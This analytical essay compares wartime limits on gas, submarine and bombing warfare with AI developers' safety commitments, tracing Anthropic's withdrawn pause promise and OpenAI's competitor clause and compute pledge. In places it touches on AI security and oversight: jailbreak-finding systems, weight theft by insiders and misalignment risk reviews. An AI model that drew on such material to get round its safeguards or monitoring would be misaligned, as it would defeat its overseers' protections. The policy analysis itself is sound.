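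This objection applies only partly to Legro's cases. In the table, culture and realism lead to different predictions in six of the eight cases, and the cultural prediction is correct in five of those six. Few studies of culture have so many cases in which the theories' predictions differ.

The comparison is weakest in the gas cases because the table uses a crude version of realism. It predicts that Germany and the Soviet Union would use gas because it would have helped them on the battlefield. Many realists would also consider the enemy's power to retaliate. If realism includes deterrence, it predicts restraint in all three gas cases, and its score rises from three to five. The two theories then make different predictions in only four cases, and culture is right in three. Random guessing would get at least three of the four right 31 percent of the time.

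On these numbers, culture still predicts the outcomes for submarines and bombing between Britain and Germany better than rival behavior does, but the gas cases no longer help to show which theory is the better predictor.

Several cultural theorists, including Richard Price, answered Desch in the same journal the next year. One common reply to critics like him is that culture and interest are not really competing explanations, because states need beliefs to work out their interests. Legro makes this argument in his two-step account. The reply is reasonable, but if the same document can show either a strategic calculation or the culture behind it, the cultural theory cannot be refuted wherever officers gave sensible reasons for what they wanted. Cases in which the reasons were poor, such as the RAF's untested bombing forecasts of 1940, are more useful for testing the theory.

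### What a century of wars shows about reciprocity

Legro also tested whether international norms explain the wartime pattern. In his 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?*, he judged each prohibition by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. He found that organizational culture accounted for the outcomes better than these qualities did. Because he studied only three prohibitions, his results support few conclusions about the effects of treaties in general.

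James Morrow, a political scientist, collected far more cases. His draft chapters from a New York University seminar on international law (IILJ, *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, 2009) cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each observation is one country's conduct toward one enemy on one issue, such as gas, prisoners or bombing, so Germany's treatment of French prisoners and France's treatment of German prisoners count separately. Researchers used histories and news reports to judge how serious and frequent the violations were.

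The researchers excluded most cases where they had to assume typical behavior for lack of evidence, which left 947 observations. Countries complied fully in 41 percent of them and committed only minor or infrequent violations in another 32 percent. Serious violations were frequent in 21 percent, and countries practically ignored the rules in 6 percent.

Enemies tended to behave alike. The two sides had the same level of compliance in 580 of the 1,066 entries in a table comparing their conduct, and were more than one level apart in only 76. This comparison could be misleading, because each side's conduct both affects and responds to the other's. Morrow therefore replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a statistical estimate based on other factors, and still found a link between the two sides' conduct.

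When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each responded to the other's violations between 28 and 162 percent more strongly than in other cases, depending on the comparison. Ratification by itself had less effect. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow 2007) reports that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, while ratification made no difference to the conduct of other states. In the draft, democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all. About a third of that effect came from bombing, because there was no treaty on it to ratify and democracies ran most of the major campaigns.

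The United States is an exception to this pattern. It was a democracy that had accepted the submarine rules, but it abandoned them within hours of entering the war in 1941. Germany's restraint over gas is another exception. Losing states generally complied less than others, but Germany kept its promise until it collapsed.

Unilateral restraint was rare. Morrow looked for cases in which one side obeyed the rules while the other ignored them. In most of them, the side that obeyed had little ability to retaliate. He found only seven in which a country seems to have chosen not to respond in kind, and all seven concerned the treatment of wounded soldiers. This supports the wartime finding that when one side breaks a rule, its rival usually does too. It also suggests that the months of British restraint at sea and German restraint in the air would probably have ended even if events had gone somewhat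 differently.

One of Morrow's outliers complicates the view that Britain preferred restraint in submarine warfare. The Western Allies' conduct at sea toward Italy was much worse than the statistical model predicted, and Italy's was much better. Italy lost merchant ships to submarines and had no real chance of doing the same to the Allies. Britain and Germany had by then stopped observing the limit on submarine attacks against merchant ships, so the case does not change who broke it first. But a navy with a settled dislike of such attacks might have been expected to hold back against an enemy that could not respond in kind.

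### Which limits are easier to keep

The issue a rule covered mattered as much as anything else Morrow measured. Countries complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on the treatment of civilians. The difference was about one level on his four-level compliance scale, about as large as the effect of an enemy's behavior when both sides had ratified the treaty. Relative power had little effect.

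Morrow's explanation is that some rules are easy for individuals to break. Any soldier can shoot a civilian or a surrendering enemy, and the other side cannot easily tell whether the government approved. Retaliation then starts over acts nobody ordered. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) therefore models encounters between individual soldiers as a separate game. Soldiers cannot use gas, however, until their commanders issue it.

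A third explanation for the survival of the limit on gas, alongside dislike of gas and deterrence, is that few people could break it. Accidents were therefore rarer, and governments could more easily believe that those that happened were accidental. A U-boat captain hundreds of miles from base had much more freedom, as the sinking of the Athenia showed.

Central control does not guarantee restraint, however. Commanders could withhold gas just as easily in the First World War, when Britain and Germany used it on each other on a huge scale. That case is another outlier in Morrow's data, with both sides behaving much worse than predicted. Governments or naval headquarters also made most of the decisions that ended restraint in the Second World War, including the German submarine order of October 1939, the British bombing decision of May 1940 and the American submarine order of December 1941.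 Across the whole data set, the worst violations were usually state policy too.

The issue a limit covers also doesn't explain the order in which the wartime limits failed. Conduct at sea ranks third of eight in compliance, just ahead of bombing, yet the submarine limit between Britain and Germany failed first. Something about those two countries or their situation must explain this, and the German navy's attachment to submarine warfare is a good candidate.

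Morrow's study is a limited test of Legro's theory, partly because it contains no measure of what each armed service believed about winning. Most of the codings also describe conduct over a whole war, so they show that enemies behaved alike but not who broke the rules first or how each violation led to the next. When both sides complied, the data cannot show whether they feared retaliation or never wanted to break the rule, and Legro's theory is mainly about the second kind of case.

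The same army can treat prisoners very differently depending on the enemy. Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, that Germany had ratified the relevant treaties but treated its prisoners very differently on the western and eastern fronts. The German army's general beliefs about how to win cannot explain this difference. The Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, so the contrast fits Morrow's finding about joint ratification, but Nazi racial ideology is an equally obvious explanation.

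### Training soldiers to hold back

Later research on military culture has mostly studied whether organizations can teach restraint. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross published *The Roots of Restraint in War*, which compared state armies, including those of Australia and the Philippines, with several kinds of armed group. The report concluded that teaching the law works better when instructors connect it to values the soldiers already hold, and that informal pressure from comrades can support or undermine the official rules.

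Andrew Bell, who did research for that study, has also compared officer training at West Point with the US Army's reserve officer program at civilian universities. He links more intensive instruction in the ethics and law of war to stronger support for protecting civilians. Surveys like these measure what soldiers say they would do, which may differ from what they do after losing friends in combat.

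Commanders need fighters who are willing to kill but will also stop when told to. In *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018), Amelia Hoover Green argues that political education helped the guerrillas in El Salvador's civil war control violence, because it gave fighters a reason for the limits as well as for the fighting. The United Nations truth commission received more than 22,000 complaints about the war, and attributed about 85 percent to the state and its allies and about 5 percent to the guerrillas. The two sides also differed in size, weapons and dependence on local civilians, so education cannot account for the whole gap.

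These studies make it more plausible that what an organization teaches its members affects how they use force. They support Legro's specific claim less strongly because they examine beliefs about how fighters should treat civilians, while he examines beliefs about how to win.

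## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to stop training and releasing more capable models if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time. It was the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind, and eleven others have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise, arguing mainly that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

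### How the pause would have worked

The policy's if-then commitments matched each dangerous level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 required better protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

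Anthropic meant a pause to be a last resort. In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalls hoping that the threat of a delayed launch would push its staff to finish safeguards on time, and that other companies would copy the policy. It already suspected in 2023 that it could not meet the highest safeguard levels alone, but it hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time models were capable enough to require those levels.

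The promise also depended on noticing a dangerous capability early. Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, and the tests had to leave enough margin to give warning before a model reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses in the first year. For example, one round of tests was three days late, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the margin. None of the lapses was serious, but in three of the four cases Anthropic changed the policy as part of the remedy, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months.

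### Exceptions for rivals and a narrower security standard

The promise always had an exception that depended on what other AI developers did. Williams and Freund explain that in the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and it would then press the US government to regulate.

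This clause was in a footnote. The opening lines of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describe the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and do not mention rivals.

The main changes across all the versions are these:

| Version | Date | Changes that affect the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards lag; exception for an extreme emergency |
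| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; broader exception for rivals' conduct |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; end of the promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider covered by ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | End of the promise to pause; company plans separated from advice to the industry |
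| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised research threshold; fewer employees entitled to see unredacted risk reports |

In May 2025, Anthropic reduced the protection its ASL-3 security standard required against theft by its own staff. Until then, the standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider, or against anyone whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak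 (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway.

That argument is reasonable for the weapons risk, but the timing is awkward. Anthropic relaxed the requirement on 14 May, just before it would have applied, and put ASL-3 into effect later that month. Anthropic did not mention competitors. A company may weaken a promise simply because it's hard to keep, so not every weakened promise is evidence for a theory about rivalry.

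### What replaced the promise in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the structure the company introduced in February. It was still the latest version in early November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The policy now has two lists of safeguards for each capability threshold. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the second contains what it thinks every frontier developer should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

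The difference is largest for AI that can automate research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a major state could not steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of its AI development and have AI search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks. A company could do all of this and still be vulnerable to theft by a state.

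Two new kinds of document partly replace the old promise. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company will publicly grade its own progress and try not to lower goals merely because it can't reach them. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use.

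The reports include a check on arguments about competition. A developer might argue that its model adds little danger because rivals' models are just as risky. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

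### Appendix A and the burden of proof

Version 3.0 also introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the current text, two of its three scenarios involve "highly capable" models, meaning models past the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
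- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk. It will then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not require a delay in what seems the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

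Williams and Freund point out that under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it is clearly ahead. The two policies might lead to much the same result if Anthropic had perfect information, but companies know little about each other's unreleased models and security. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says that Anthropic would find it very hard to learn how well its competitors control their risks. When the evidence is unclear, Anthropic can now continue with weaker safeguards, whereas the old policy required it to keep the strong ones.

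Britain and Germany also knew little about each other's poison gas, but both were still bound by their promises. Under Appendix A, however, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is uncertain.

### A situation that "has not yet arisen"

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

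The February change is hard to classify as a first break. Anthropic changed its stated preference but not its conduct, since it gave up a promise before it had to act on it and kept the safeguards it already had. The limit was also only loosely shared, because OpenAI had adopted its own clause on rival developers in 2025.

Strict reciprocity cannot explain this revision. Under strict reciprocity, Anthropic would have kept the promise until a rival went ahead without safeguards, and the competitor clause of 2024 already allowed for that case. Anthropic instead acted on a forecast, as Dowding did when he argued for bombing Germany in May 1940. Its step was much less drastic, because it only revised a document and told everyone in advance. But a rival that reads the new policy has one less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, so the revision could help bring about what Anthropic forecast.

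The evidence for the forecast is plausible but thin. Anthropic cites slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. Karnofsky says some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity, but does not name them.

Realism explains the timing well, because the old promise was becoming harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two thresholds for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence. Version 3.0 then replaced both thresholds with a single one, based on the higher. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next set of thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development,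 potentially for years, or limiting it almost as severely.

Anthropic also kept the promises that were easiest to keep. It still commits unconditionally to the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found manageable. It moved the harder promises to the industry list. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, which counts against the idea that it was a last-minute escape.

The model of repeated dealings leaves out the outcome Anthropic says it fears, in which it holds back and a rival does not. Call the value of this outcome S, and let q be the probability that the rivals would hold back too. Anthropic says it would like the whole industry to be careful, so suppose that it values R, mutual restraint, above T, going ahead while others hold back. In a single decision, holding back then pays when

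q ≥ (P − S) / (P − S + R − T).

With R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, Anthropic needs at least an even chance that its rivals will hold back for a pause to be worthwhile. If it thinks falling behind would be a disaster, so that S is −1, it needs a 75 percent chance. A company can therefore sincerely want everyone to be careful and still refuse to go first, if it values staying in the lead highly enough.

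### What Anthropic believed about the frontier

The cultural theory requires evidence of that belief from before 2026, and some exists. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that much safety research requires large models, and warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. The next month, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

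Anthropic wrote one of these documents for the public and the other to raise money, so they are weaker evidence than private correspondence would be. But both are older than the policy, so the company can't have written them to justify a change made three years later.

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He acknowledges that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

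This belief is more moderate than believing that only the leading company can do good. Amodei writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. But although filters against weapons research do not undermine the strategy, a long pause by Anthropic alone would.

The cultural theory therefore predicts what happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the rule that threatened its strategy for winning and kept the ones that didn't. Realism predicts the same thing, because that rule was also the burdensome one. The case would favor the cultural theory over realism only if a company in a similar position but with different beliefs had kept a similar promise.

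The theory also has to explain why Anthropic promised to pause in 2023, when it already believed that it should stay near the frontier. Perhaps the dangerous models seemed far off and the promise seemed easy to make. Or people inside the company may have disagreed about what the promise meant, and the later dispute is some evidence of this.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky argues that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea for them in 2023. He says the aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to create agreement about the risks. In his early writing on if-then commitments, he suggested an escape clause that would apply if a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. He does wish, though, that the original policy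 had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

He also thinks that keeping the promise would have done harm. The promise gave Anthropic a reason to deny that its models had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could stop the company's work. He expects that in the politics of 2026, a company that paused alone would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

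Critics answer that Anthropic's staff had described the policy very differently. One recalls employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Others say that people made career decisions because of the promise, and that a commitment the company can rewrite is not a commitment. Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He also says that the revision took a year of work, so it was hardly something Anthropic could do at any time.

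Karnofsky isn't a neutral witness, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president. The critics' recollections are also hard to check. But the company's own 2025 summary supports them on the main point, because it gave no indication that the promise depended on rivals. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

Anthropic changed the policy in February without breaching it. It made the change openly, by the procedure the policy allowed, before any model had required a pause. But others had relied on the assurance it gave up, and the competitor clause does not excuse this, since Anthropic itself says the situation the clause covered had not arisen. It is fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew a promise than that it violated one, though the difference may not matter much to a rival or a government deciding how much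 to trust the next promise.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

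### Safeguards kept and added since February

Anthropic has not lowered its protections against biological and chemical misuse. It still has to maintain the ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), and it has promised protections at least as strong against a wider range of weapons work.

Anthropic has also met some of its new goals. By April 2026 it had started the security research projects on its first Roadmap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. In February Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this, so the goal was not trivial. These successes support Karnofsky's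 view that companies work harder toward goals they can reach. But none of them required Anthropic to let a rival gain on it.

Outside review has gone further than the policy required. METR examined two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. Anthropic restricted the review of the section on the speed of AI research more heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Competition therefore limits Anthropic's new transparency as well as its old promise to pause.

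### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Less than nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic reached the kind of threshold it had written the promise for. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November, made as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. The company had determined that it met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models". Under the policy, the threshold is met if AI capabilities are improving, or will improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause.

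The evidence suggested that the models were close to the threshold. Anthropic's August report put the speedup at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the report's private version that it was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models available in July had already crossed the threshold, although it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

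As Karnofsky understood the old policy, reaching a similar threshold would have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed thieves or pause. The new policy requires it to carry out its own list of plans and submit heavily redacted Risk Reports to outside review. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold once doing so no longer threatened to halt its work, which gives some support to Karnofsky's argument that the old policy discouraged honesty. But a company about to sell shares must disclose important risks to investors, which could explain the announcement just as well.

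On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the decision. Lotz describes a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both accounts may be right, since Lotz also mentions paused launches among the company's voluntary practices.

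Neither the cultural theory nor realism easily explains the delay, because Anthropic slowed down without any promise from its rivals. The commitments in Appendix A do not obviously explain it either. The duty to delay when in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a race, but it is shorter than the usual gap. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the news. The company had faced mounting criticism from safety researchers, several of whom had broken with it in recent months. A short delay that pleases critics and doesn't alarm investors is a weak test of whether a company will accept a real disadvantage.

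A second measure follows the policy's division between company plans and advice to the industry. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

Anthropic's staffing decisions may be more informative than either delay. Amodei says that the company has moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run its models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, are to follow. These figures come from the chief executive. If they are right, Anthropic is giving up some of its capacity to compete, and recovering it would take longer than restarting a training run.

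## OpenAI's safety commitments and its clause on rival developers

OpenAI slowed its most advanced work in August 2026, three months before Anthropic announced its own delay. It did so under its Preparedness Framework, a set of if-then commitments with an exception for when rivals are careless. Two older promises, to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and to reserve computing power for safety research, have fared worse.

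### The offer to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

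The clause went beyond ordinary restraint, since OpenAI would have helped a rival win. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such a rival. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to building AGI. Because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, OpenAI could nearly always deny that anyone else was about to build it first.

In February 2023, OpenAI still cited the offer as one way its structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the offer out of the company's new principles, published in April 2026 as *Our principles*. Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a much weaker promise because it does not require any developer to stop competing.

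Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside, and mentions its rivalry with Anthropic. But OpenAI has not formally withdrawn its offer to do so. The Charter was still on its website in June 2026 with the clause intact, and in November OpenAI's *Safety* page still linked to it. Altman promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but the post gives no reason for omitting the clause. No major rival had made a similar offer, so the omission can't have been a response to a rival breaking one.

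The Charter also contains evidence of how OpenAI thought it would win. OpenAI wrote it before the later changes, though for the public. The Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Altman's 2026 post adds that OpenAI's hesitation to release GPT-2, over a worry he now calls misplaced, led it to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models step by step and learning from each release. A company with these beliefs would be expected to accept rules that make a release safer and resist rules that stop it from competing.

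Changes in wording can mislead, though. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit company, but the mission sentence in the 2018 Charter doesn't contain that word either.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

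The promise would have become easier to keep as the company grew. If OpenAI doubled its computing power every year, the pledged amount would equal 10 percent of the total after one year and about 1 percent after four. But in 2023 and 2024, the team needed the same scarce chips as the people building products.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups. In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities. He said that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing the 20 percent.

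Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then defended the company's record on safe deployment but gave no figures for the team's computing power. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so he soon had an interest in the dispute, but the other sources make the account credible.

No rival had broken a similar pledge. The promise was also not restraint in the strict sense, since OpenAI did not expect its rivals to set aside a fifth of their chips. It is still some of the best evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because it shows how the company allocated chips when safety research and products competed for them.

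### What the Preparedness Framework requires

In December 2023, OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would score each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the score was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if the score was high or lower.

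Version 2, published as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, kept only the two upper levels:

- A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.
- A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat. It needs safeguards during development as well, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

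A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The new version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI removed persuasion, arguing that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm and that other policies could handle them. It did not claim that a rival had abandoned similar tests. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, found the argument for removing persuasion unconvincing. Another comparison, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, preferred the new version's reasoning and its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but found the sections on safeguards so vague about the level of assurance that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

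### How the competitor clause works

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards because of what a rival does. The steps are as follows:

1. Another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of the three areas, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.
2. OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened.
3. OpenAI judges that weakening its own safeguards in that area would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
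4. It publicly acknowledges the change.
5. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, but the clause also covers one that develops it. In both cases OpenAI must confirm that the rival has acted, so the clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold. A forecast like Dowding's in May 1940 would not meet OpenAI's requirement.

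Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. OpenAI included the fifth step to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets a low minimum because OpenAI only has to stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI's protection scored 8 on a ten-point scale and the rival's scored 2, this step alone would let OpenAI drop to 3. If every company had the same clause, all the others could end up just above the least careful one.

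The third step should prevent this, but how well it does so depends on the danger. If anyone can already use a rival's unguarded model to design a weapon, somewhat weaker filters at OpenAI may add little risk. The argument for relaxing safeguards is much weaker when the danger is a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a second careless company adds a second chance of an accident. If each company had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a model in a year, the chance that at least one did would be nearly 4 percent.

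OpenAI can also consider rivals without invoking the clause. When its staff judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they must consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the public evidence about those models' safeguards. Under this ordinary review, OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's conduct affected the result.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. It would have had to say so publicly, and its statements during the framework's hardest test, in August and September 2026, describe only stronger safeguards. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the baseline risk has influenced its decisions.

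### Similar provisions at Google DeepMind and Meta

Two rivals had already published provisions of this kind in February 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats the safety of frontier AI as a "global public good". It says that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant developer applies them, and that Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

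Meta's Frontier AI Framework has no separate exception tied to rivals' actions, but rivals can affect whether a model meets its thresholds. Meta promises to stop developing a model that reaches the highest risk level, which applies if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A new model may not qualify if existing tools already make the same harm possible.

| Company | What others must do | What the company may then do | Conditions tied to the provision |
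|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develop or release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Weaken its safeguards in that area | Confirm, announce and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt its own | No public notice or minimum |
| Meta | Make the same harm possible already | Treat its model as below the threshold | No public notice or minimum |

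OpenAI borrowed from Meta's framework the requirement that a risk be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the harm with existing tools. But OpenAI suggests tools available in 2021 as the comparison, and its High threshold for biology explicitly uses that year. A rival's reckless release in 2026 therefore doesn't change what counts as High at OpenAI, although it may change the safeguards OpenAI requires.

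As written, OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three. It was also the last, which loosely fits reciprocity, since OpenAI made its promises conditional after the other companies had done so. But those companies had only reserved the right to relax their safeguards, and OpenAI's announcement did not identify any rival that had broken a limit.

### Shorter testing

The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported on 11 April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4 was tested for about six months before its release in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

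OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It had given a similar reply in July 2024, after the Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed GPT-4o's tests into about a week. The company acknowledged the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

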